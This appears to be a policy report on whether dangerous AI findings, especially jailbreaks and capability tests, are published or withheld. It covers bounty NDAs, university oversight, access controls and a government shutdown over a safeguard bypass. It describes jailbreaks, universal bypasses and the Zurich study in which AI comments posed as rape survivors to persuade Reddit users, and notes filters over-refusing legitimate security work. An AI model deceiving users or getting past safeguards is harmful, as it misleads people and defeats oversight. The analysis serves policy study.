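Rando complains that these papers have little value, but he does not argue that they are dangerous. A paper that repeats a known weakness gives attackers little they lacked, so the race to get credit for such papers does limited harm. The papers he would reward are a greater concern. He thinks conferences should accept papers that break strong safeguards, and FAR.AI's tests suggest that publishing a working method does the most harm where safeguards are strongest. If reviewers followed his advice, they would accept fewer jailbreak papers, but the ones they accepted would on average be more useful to attackers.

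### How many papers appear

Iyer and colleagues used Promptfoo's database of language-model security papers, which Promptfoo had collected from arXiv. They found attacks on working models in 863 of the 932 papers they started with.

| Year | Papers discussing attacks |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 45 |
| 2024 | 194 |
| 2025 | 365 |
| 2026, to 10 April | 259 |

The rate at which papers entered Promptfoo's database barely changed between the first and second halves of 2025, then rose sharply in the first hundred days of 2026. Promptfoo does not publish its criteria for including papers, so some of the growth may come from more thorough collection. At the 2026 rate, about 230 other papers would enter this one database while a group waited 90 days to publish, although most would concern different attacks.

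*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes a narrower search of major AI conferences, which found 433 papers. Its two authors kept 76 after excluding work on image models, code generation and other subjects outside their review.

The yearly counts show that research on attacks grew quickly while companies and ethicists were asking for restraint. They do not show how many papers contained a usable method, and they exclude any findings that researchers withheld entirely.

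### Bounties and prizes

Prize money often goes to researchers who agree to keep their findings secret. The largest bug bounties for jailbreaks now come with a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI has run several such programmes for jailbreaks that get its models to answer dangerous questions about biology. *Bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describe the first two. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) followed in April, and in July OpenAI announced a permanent private programme in *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Anthropic sets out similar terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

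| Programme | Main reward | What participants must keep confidential |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all ten test questions; $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts | All prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all five questions | The same |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Covered by an agreement that participants sign |
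| Anthropic, March 2026 | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Jailbreaks, test questions, details of the safeguards and almost everything else |

Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's July 2026 notice gives the number of participants, so outsiders cannot work out an entrant's chance of winning. FAR.AI spent about $14,200 on its unsuccessful search. Someone who spent that much pursuing a $50,000 prize would need a better than 28% chance of success to break even, not counting their own time. Anthropic lowers the cost by giving participants free access to the model, but a failed attempt still usually earns nothing, while an academic can often write a paper about a partial success.

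In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models and announced a $500,000 challenge, open to anyone, to find new risks in them. Within hours a hobbyist known as Pliny the Liberator posted on X that he had jailbroken them. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, notes that going public had probably hurt his chance of a prize. He may have valued the attention more than the money, or thought he was unlikely to win.

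### Which flaws companies pay for

Most AI companies do not offer to buy jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell substantial AI products. They took the companies from nine product categories compiled by the research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and standard security files for rules on reporting flaws. They found 168 policy documents and more closely analysed the 48 that mentioned AI flaws, including earlier versions that showed how the rules had changed.

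Of the companies studied, 36% had no reporting channel. Another 40% paid bounties, but many of their policies covered only ordinary software flaws, and just 18% of all the companies mentioned AI flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, but only three accepted them as eligible reports. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that exposed customers' data or let someone copy a model.

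Google excluded jailbreaks because, in its view, they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws it can fix directly, and it accepted reports of them through another channel, without a reward. OpenAI's biological bounties are therefore an exception for a small and especially dangerous class of jailbreak.

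Companies have also been slow to offer an alternative to publication. Academics published the first attack for copying a model in 2016, but Piao and colleagues found no policy that explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft changed theirs in 2023. Some companies may have accepted these reports earlier under general rules. Piao and colleagues reviewed policies up to August 2025 but could not see the terms of the private bounties that ten of the companies ran.

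For most jailbreaks, a researcher who keeps quiet gives up the credit and gets no money. The companies have concentrated their rewards on universal jailbreaks that produce biological information, where silence benefits the public most. This is a sensible use of the money, but it doesn't slow the publication of other attacks.

### What a non-disclosure agreement buys

Anthropic requires everyone it accepts into the programme to sign the agreement before they receive the test questions and access to the model. Participants may tell others that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Because everyone signs at the start, these limits also apply to participants who win nothing.

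The published terms give no end date for this duty, although the agreement itself may. Under coordinated disclosure, by contrast, researchers can usually publish after about 90 days. A doctoral student who joined the programme could spend months on an attack and be unable to include it in a thesis. Anthropic, however, may publish any data that participants submit, and its terms do not require it to name the person who found the flaw.

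These agreements also cover more than methods that attackers could copy. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 terms cover all findings, so a participant could not even announce that a safeguard had failed. Advocates of voluntary restraint usually want researchers to publish the failure and leave out the method. Under a bounty, the public may learn of the failure only if the company chooses to report it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) write in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that some AI researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings, so such pressure is not confined to bounties.

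The public loses less when a company tests a safeguard that nobody yet relies on. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier Anthropic programme in which participants attacked filters that the company had not yet deployed, so it could repair them before release.

An agreement binds only the people who sign it. A hobbyist or rival laboratory that finds the same jailbreak can still publish it, and the participant who found it first could not claim priority without breaking the contract. A bounty can therefore stop one likely publisher and help the company repair the flaw sooner, but it cannot keep the finding secret if others are close to discovering it too.

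### Authors who held back and still got credit

Several teams have withheld dangerous material without losing recognition. SecureBio kept most of the Virology Capabilities Test private, but the test drew attention from the press, Congress and the European Commission. The DNA-screening team restricted some of its data and still published in *Science*. MLCommons withheld the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark and, according to Maple and colleagues, has contributed advice on responsible disclosure to an international standard.

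Individual authors also withhold details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that AI agents could identify people in a set of interviews released by Anthropic. Its author reported the problem to the company and published the result without the tools, the code or the details of the procedure. *ADVERSA* (2026) withheld the prompts that had worked against commercial models but offered them to researchers who asked. Its author did not notify the companies, reasoning that the general techniques were already well known. Both authors evidently thought a partial account was still worth publishing, though this doesn't show how much credit they received.

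These authors lose little credit by leaving out the method, because most of the credit goes to whoever showed that something was possible. An unknown student may lose more, because readers are likely to trust SecureBio when it says it has the evidence but may want to see a newcomer's prompts before believing the result. Some authors also have a principled reason to share more. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a guide for researchers who study attacks on language systems, recommends releasing code when appropriate, because attackers will find the time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are short of time.

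Credit and prize money therefore do not outweigh every kind of restraint. Researchers can leave out a prompt and keep most of the credit. They can often wait to release a finding until peer review ends, which takes months, although they risk someone else publishing first. If they never disclose the finding, they get no academic credit, and only a few bounties offer anything in exchange.

This conclusion is based on a few visible successes, and there seems to be no survey of how jailbreak researchers weigh credit and prize money against restraint. Longpre and colleagues based their account of why researchers avoid some tests on informal conversations. Piao and colleagues call for studies of bug hunters' experience with AI disclosure rules. A useful survey would cover how often researchers had withheld a result, whether a rival then published it, and whether they had turned down a bounty to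 remain free to publish. It would need to include people who left the field or never published, since they may have lost the most by holding back.

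## Does university oversight reach studies of AI capabilities?

In some fields, a university can forbid its researchers from starting a study. American universities review biomedical research through three kinds of committee, which NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes as the "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. (The NIH, or National Institutes of Health, is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.) An ethics board protects the people being studied, an animal committee protects laboratory animals, and a biosafety committee checks that laboratories handle hazardous material safely. Universities that take federal money for the life sciences also have to look for dual-use research. Nearly all of these requirements exclude a study that only puts questions to a chatbot.

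### What an ethics board may consider

In the United States, ethics boards are called institutional review boards and work under federal regulations known as the Common Rule. A board can approve, demand changes to, or refuse a study that the regulations cover.

A university review board's authority depends on whether the study has human subjects. The National Academies reprint the definition that the health department used from 1981, which the government has since revised. It covered any living individual about whom an investigator, "whether professional or student", obtained data by dealing with that person, or obtained identifiable private information. A doctoral student therefore needs approval just as a professor does. But a language model is not a living individual, so someone who sends it a thousand harmful questions is not studying a human subject under that definition.

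Some capability studies involve people. Virologists took the Virology Capabilities Test, and a review board could treat their scores as data about them and ask whether they had consented and whether anyone could identify them. This would not give the board authority over the models' scores.

The Common Rule also limits which harms a board may weigh. According to the text in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a board must find the risks to subjects reasonable given the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the research. This restriction is sensible, because without it a board could stop a study of poverty or crime if its members disliked the policies that might follow. But it also keeps the board from considering what a malicious reader might do with a published jailbreak.

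SACHRP, a committee that advises the American health department on research ethics, takes a wider view of the boards' job. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, it recommends that boards identify and try to reduce research risks to living people who are not subjects, and says many boards already do so. It considers the worry about "mission creep" legitimate, but no excuse for ignoring such people. The recommendation could plausibly protect a volunteer's family, but it is much harder to apply to the victims of an attack by someone who read the published research years later. The committee is also only advisory, so it cannot repeal the rule on long-range effects.

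### Dual-use policy from 2012 to 2024

Dual-use review does consider what others might do with a result, but the U.S. government built it around dangerous germs, shortly after a dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular review of research that the government funded or carried out with certain pathogens and toxins. In 2014 a companion policy gave duties to institutions that received federal life sciences funding. Both policies covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, as the White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* explains for the 2012 policy. The government told institutions that it had kept the scope small because many of them had never done this kind of oversight.

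The definition of dual-use research of concern was much broader than the list of 15 agents. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the health department's emergency-preparedness office, quotes the definition, which covers life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. A study of how well a chatbot advises people who grow viruses might fit that definition, but the policies would not have covered it because nobody in such a study works with one of the listed agents. Universities were free to review other research, but the government would not oversee those reviews.

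A new policy in May 2024 was the first of these to deal with computers at any length, in a section of voluntary guidance. The U.S. government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever funded it, if the work could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. It encouraged them to weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and data responsibly. The section was written with biological design tools in mind. A general chatbot that explains why a cell culture died does not obviously enable anyone to design a pathogen.

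COGR, an association of research universities, noted that the NIH likewise "strongly encourages" institutions to oversee projects without federal money but did not require it. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, but on 5 May the president signed an order to revise or replace it.

### The policy of July 2026

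The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of germs and defines the research it covers by its consequences. It mainly targets dangerous gain-of-function research. Work with a biological agent falls into this category if it could do serious harm to society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include making the agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund research that only might turn out to be of this kind, but first the university and then a single government-wide body must review it.

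Under the clause on computation, the policy applies to a proposal that includes plans to create or modify, in the laboratory, an agent derived from computational work, if the agent would meet the definition. Purely computational research, including the design of new agents on a computer, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a November briefing for Congress, gives the same interpretation. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that the administration chose this over a ban on funding biological research that uses AI.

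The exception concerns foreign partners, regardless of how dangerous the result is. Research involves an entity of concern if it takes place in a country of concern, or if an institution or individual of concern conducts it outside the United States. The policy gave officials 120 days, until mid-November, to draw up lists. An American group that works with a listed laboratory to design proteins could lose its federal funding for the project, but a group doing identical work with a partner in Ohio could not lose funding under this exception.

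The ban exempts purely computational work, but universities may still have to review it. A university that takes federal money for the life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, whoever funds it. The policy counts bioinformatics as a life science, so a careful administrator could send the form to someone who tests chatbots on virology. The study would almost always fall outside the definition, because it does not involve research with a biological agent.

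The drafters list an information hazard among the harms that could count as serious consequences for society, a point that the CITI Program, which trains research staff, also highlights. Investigators have to consider informational risks when they assess a proposal, but these provisions apply only after someone has proposed to work with an agent.

The policy's provisions on publication are mostly advisory. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on possible gain-of-function work, and an approved plan for reducing risk may include warning a publisher before submission. One firmer sentence says that institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the security of life sciences research, but it comes with no test or procedure. A cautious university lawyer might invoke it against a chatbot paper, though ASPR's *United States Government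 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary, says the policy is "not intended to impede" researchers who conduct or publish basic or applied work.

### Who can lose what

The penalties apply to investigators and institutions that receive federal money. An agency can suspend or end a grant and bar the offender from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It can also treat one researcher's violation as the university's own, so administrators have a strong reason to be cautious. Before applying for funds, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the work meets the definitions, and the government's review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's analysis, adds that a false statement could make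 an institution liable under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money obtained by deceit.

Anyone who takes no federal money risks much less by ignoring the policy. It "strongly encouraged" institutions without such funding to set up equivalent oversight, and warned that not doing so might count against them in later applications for funds or contracts. The government concedes in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities. The Congressional Research Service likewise finds no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers certain listed agents and toxins.

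The review system is also new, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. The CITI Program points out that the policy contradicts itself about which institutions need one. One passage requires a review body only where federally funded research has gain-of-function potential, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life sciences funding. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects the NIH paused in 2025 stay suspended until the agencies have finished their guidance and review arrangements.

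### One student, three studies

Suppose a doctoral student in computer science wants to know how much dangerous biology people can learn from a chatbot. Her university receives federal money for the life sciences, but she is funded by a private scholarship and has no federal grant. In the simplest study, she would send 200 questions about dangerous viruses to four commercial chatbots, with and without a jailbreak, and grade the answers. She could also recruit 60 volunteers and compare the plans they write with and without a chatbot. Or she could join a laboratory, use a model to redesign a virus, and then make that virus.

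| Office | Chatbot only | With volunteers | With laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | No ground, since she studies no people | Reviews consent, privacy and risk to the volunteers | No ground, unless she also studies people |
| Biosafety committee | No ground, since she handles nothing biological | No ground | Reviews the genetic material and how she contains it |
| Dual-use review | At most a form, since no biological agent is involved | The same | Checks the work against the definition and reports it if it qualifies |

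The chatbot study would probably reach arXiv without any of these offices reading it. Her supervisor or thesis committee could object, but neither would have a federal rule to apply. A grant would not change much, because the 2026 policy binds investigators who seek federal funds for life sciences research, and her grant would more likely come from a computer-science programme. The AI company is more likely to notice her. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said people had used its models in ways that got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim they meant harm.

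If she used volunteers, she would need to go through the ethics board. The Common Rule mainly covers federally supported research, but universities commonly apply the same review to other studies of people. The board would ask whether the volunteers knew what they would be reading, and whether a record of someone asking about weapons could get that person into trouble. It might tell her to destroy the transcripts to protect the volunteers, which would also keep the transcripts away from attackers. If the chatbot made beginners far more competent, the board could not treat that as a reason to keep the paper private.

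The current biosafety rules cover nearly everyone who does laboratory work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They are a condition of NIH funding, and NIH (2026) describes them as applying to institutions it supports that do such work. A researcher's own scholarship therefore doesn't affect whether the rules cover her. In August the NIH proposed extending the rules to natural disease agents and toxins, but still only in laboratory settings.

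To get the virus made, she would have to order DNA. The Congressional Research Service says that since 5 November 2026, federal policy has required everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy DNA from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. The policy does not necessarily impose duties on the developers of the AI tools that produced the design.

Even here the dual-use policy is weaker than its title suggests. Her work on the virus receives no federal money, so the funding ban does not apply. The university must identify the project and report it once a year to its main federal funder in the life sciences, but it is only "strongly encouraged" to have plans for stopping such work. Most universities would surely stop it anyway, given what they could lose. They face no comparable pressure to stop the chatbot study, although a working jailbreak is far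 easier to copy from a paper than a laboratory experiment is.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

European ethics committees can have even less power than American ones, as a study at the University of Zurich showed in 2025. Over about four months, its researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They did not tell the forum's members. Some of the accounts falsely claimed personal experience, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model guessed the other person's age, sex and politics from their old posts to tailor the argument to them.

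In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. This was a dangerous capability finding because it suggested that an undisclosed AI could sway strangers in an ordinary online argument.

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand. It told the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers went ahead anyway. They could do so because, as the university later explained, the committee's recommendations were not binding and responsibility lay with the researchers. The forum's moderators complained that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without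 consulting the committee again.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication of the paper. The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but at first it declined the request, saying that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings. After several days of public anger and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the university announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish and that the committee would review such studies more strictly.

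The committee did not stop the study, nor did the university stop the paper, and the result became known anyway because the draft was already circulating. The complaint was about how the researchers had treated Reddit's users. If they had measured the same persuasive power on paid volunteers who knew about the experiment, an ethics committee would have had little reason to object, but anyone planning a propaganda campaign could have learned just as much.

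### Viruses that a model designed

Laboratory oversight had a clearer role in a study from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. In September 2025 the team posted a preprint describing complete virus genomes that it had generated with versions of Evo, a genetic AI model. The team started from a small, much-studied virus that infects bacteria, had about 300 of the AI-generated designs made as DNA, and put them into *E. coli*. Sixteen produced working viruses. Mixtures of these viruses could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus. This might one day help treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

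As precautions, the authors chose a template that infects only bacteria and used harmless strains in the experiments, and Evo's original training data left out human viruses. These choices made the viruses in this study safe to handle, but they are less of an obstacle to someone with different data who wants to apply the published method to a different virus.

The 2026 policy did not exist when this study was done, but the study would almost certainly have passed under it. A virus that kills bacteria counts as a "biological agent" on a literal reading, because the definition includes harm to any living organism. Some of the designs might also have altered which bacteria the virus could infect, which is one of the seven outcomes. But killing harmless bacteria does not have serious consequences for society. The timing of the check matters more, because the policy would have applied only once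 the team planned to build the viruses, and not while it was adapting the model and generating genomes. Another group could reuse that earlier part of the work without the team's permission. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants Congress to close this gap by extending oversight to in silico research.

### An institute that reviews computer work by choice

Without waiting for Congress, the Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research centre in Michigan, turned the government's voluntary 2024 suggestion on computer work into an internal rule in its *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025). The institute largely keeps the listed dangerous pathogens and toxins off its premises, so this rule is more likely to affect its scientists than the rules on handling those agents.

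A scientist there needs permission for a computational project if it meets two conditions. It must involve a pathogen or toxin on the institute's 95-entry list, or a harmful component of one. Experts must also reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or a toxin that standard tests no longer detect. The outcome need not be probable, but it must be more than a remote technical possibility.

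The scientist writes to the vice president for research protections, who consults the biosafety and export-control committees as needed and aims to reply within 60 days. If the answer is yes, the scientist agrees in writing to a plan that can cover how to share results and data, and then reports every year. A scientist who ignores the rule can lose the project or the job, whether or not they have a federal grant.

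It would still miss most dangerous AI findings. A researcher would need permission to ask a model to redesign a listed toxin, but probably not to test whether a chatbot gives correct advice about that toxin, because the test does not make the toxin more poisonous. A rule that covered such a study would have to apply to a different kind of outcome, such as a published method for getting hazardous instructions out of a model. Reviewers would also need different expertise, since biosafety committee members are not chosen for their knowledge of language models.

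### Rules in Europe and China

The main British funders of biomedical research ask applicants to consider whether others could misuse their results. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, asks applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment that covers both potential misuse and AI. The question about misuse is more relevant to dangerous AI findings than anything on an American ethics board's list, and it applies even to research that doesn't involve pathogens. But only applicants for this funding answer it, and they do so before the research has produced a finding.

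China's rules are the broadest on paper. National measures on science and technology ethics that took effect in December 2023 require review of research on people and animals, as well as work that may endanger health, public order or the environment. Institutions working on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas, and outside experts must re-examine certain projects, including algorithms that can sway public opinion. A Chinese version of the Zurich experiment could have needed review by both a committee and outside experts, and a committee in China would at least have a legal basis for examining the doctoral student's chatbot study.

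## Does control of access to models control the findings?

A university's committees would probably never look at a study that only asks a chatbot questions, but the company running the chatbot can see every question. The doctoral student with 200 questions about dangerous viruses needs access to four developers' services, and each developer can record what she asks, block the answers or close her account. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that this gives AI developers more control over researchers than older internet companies have. People can use a search engine without an account, and outsiders can read many social media posts, but a chatbot shows its answers only to the person who asked.

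### Terms of service

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid "bypassing any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its business contract contains the same ban. The company may also close an account if its use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", according to the copy of the clause in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). Read literally, that clause could cover a paper that embarrasses OpenAI, though the company may never apply it that way.

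*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that this rules out independent red-teaming, even by people who only want to expose weaknesses. OpenAI also barred national-security and intelligence uses without its approval, but the page that said so had no direct link for requesting approval. A laboratory with a defence grant might not know whether it could use OpenAI's models at all.

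These clauses apply most clearly to jailbreaks. Merely recording which virology questions a model answers correctly does not bypass any safeguards, so the terms restrict studies like the Virology Capabilities Test less than they restrict studies of safeguards.

Closing a researcher's account ends a study but doesn't erase results already saved. Midjourney first banned Reid Southen after he had posted his results. A ban does more to prevent the next study, especially if the researcher cannot contest it. Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers and found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

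### Filters that block the test

A filter can stop a study earlier because it acts on each request as it arrives. Anthropic's Fable 5 has several filters, called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

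This is a problem for anyone measuring what Fable 5 can do. If the student's virology questions set off the filter, she would be grading Opus 4.8's answers. She would know this from the notice, but she would have no score for Fable 5.

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filters act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that they interrupted legitimate security work far more often, sometimes over terms that defenders use every day. Both findings can be right, because the average includes users who never ask about security.

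Filters treat all users alike, so a false name does not help anyone get past them. They are much less useful against someone studying the filter itself, because every request that gets through is a research finding.

### Trusted access

Both companies now relax some filters for people they have checked. In April 2026, OpenAI released a model for defensive security work and planned to offer it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing the same month with a small group of organisations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before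 similar models reached attackers.

OpenAI's scheme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table shows their main tiers in late November and early December 2026.

| Tier | Main work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malicious software, checking flaws and patches, responding to attacks | Adults, companies and governments |
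| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised attack tests and controlled research on flaws | Businesses; individuals cannot apply |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests, including writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

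An individual who applies to Anthropic describes the security work they do, has to show a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a target of two days for a decision. The company requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

Red Team Access is much harder to get. An in-house team must prove that its organisation has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A testing firm can offer an industry accreditation. Universities may apply as organisations, and a large one might qualify, but a student on her own could not. Anthropic and the American government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

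OpenAI also doesn't extend individual approval to its newest models. Someone approved individually for Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says approval is not automatic and that no purchase can guarantee it.

Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic may turn down an organisation whose main business lies outside defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. The company also considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they could also exclude a foreign university with a good research plan.

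Neither scheme is designed for people who want to test the AI company's own safeguards. OpenAI lets approved users work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, which excludes OpenAI's safeguards unless OpenAI gives permission. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to vetted users. A vetted user can therefore learn more about what a model can do to other people's software without having permission to jailbreak the model.

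The published conditions mainly cover how people use the model, and approved users can decide what to write about it. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A researcher whose next project depends on that access has a reason to show the company a draft before publishing.

### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government cut off access to a model because of a finding. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. The government then learned of the Amazon researchers' report on bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. In their tests the model had identified several software flaws and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

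On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order, which limits what a company may supply to foreign countries or foreign citizens. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it shut the models off for everyone. A script written by the programmer Simon Willison had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

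Most of the public account comes from Anthropic. In the statement that Willison quotes, the company said that the order cited national security authorities without explaining the concern, and that officials had so far given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Much less of the account comes from the government. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The article describes the Amazon finding in more alarming terms than Anthropic does, as information on how to conduct a cyberattack. It also discloses that deeplearning.ai's Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

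Also on 26 June, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the bypass, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved American organisations when The Decoder published *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Anthropic maintained throughout that the finding was minor because weaker models could reproduce it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of those that did so in Anthropic's tests. If those results are correct, the order did not keep anything in the report from foreign attackers, since they could have used Kimi.

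The claim is plausible and specific enough for others to check, but it comes from a company whose leading product was off the market. It also covers only the flaws in the report. Even if weaker models could find those, someone might have been able to use the same bypass for something worse.

The order shut down Fable 5, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it stopped Amazon's researchers from describing what they had found. A bypass is useless against a model that nobody can reach, so the shutdown gave some protection while it lasted. It also made public that a bypass existed. If a student had posted the same method as a preprint, the same order would have cut off Fable 5's customers but left the paper online.

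The people who found the bypass worked for Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing. They would have passed any identity check. As their employer, Amazon could also decide what happened to the report, whereas an independent researcher would have had no employer to make that decision. Amazon spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Anthropic and the government.

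A more serious finding soon afterwards had milder consequences. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July. The accompanying safety report disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested the model before release and found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research from disclose.io, points out that these unlocked more than the Fable 5 bypass had. The model stayed on sale. Officials had no agreed scale of severity when they acted against Fable 5, and the two cases suggest that a finding's consequences depended on more than its severity.

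Access control is strongest when the tester needs an unreleased model or a version without refusals, because only the developer can supply these. The developer can then influence almost everything about a finding. For example, AISI could test GPT-5.6 Sol early because OpenAI gave it access, and readers learned the result, but not the method, from OpenAI's own document on launch day.

### Models that need no permission

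None of this applies to an open-weight model. A researcher who has downloaded one can ask it anything, and its developer never sees the questions.

Open models are also better to study in some ways. Longpre and colleagues explain that careful work often requires access to a model's internal calculations, its versions before and after safety training, and a copy that will not change during the study. Companies rarely offer these for closed models. Researchers still want to test closed models because millions of people use them and they are usually more capable.

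How much more capable leading models are than open ones depends on the subject. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. Without early access, both used the product already on sale. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) gives the results. K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, another open model. A more realistic test had 41 tasks that required running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. K3 completed none of them, while leading models completed 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 of 32, and leading American models reached 28.5.

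On the hardest hacking tasks, then, researchers could not yet have found in K3 what they found in closed models. But in virology, GLM-5.2 already outscores the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, so closing every account at every AI company would not have prevented that finding.

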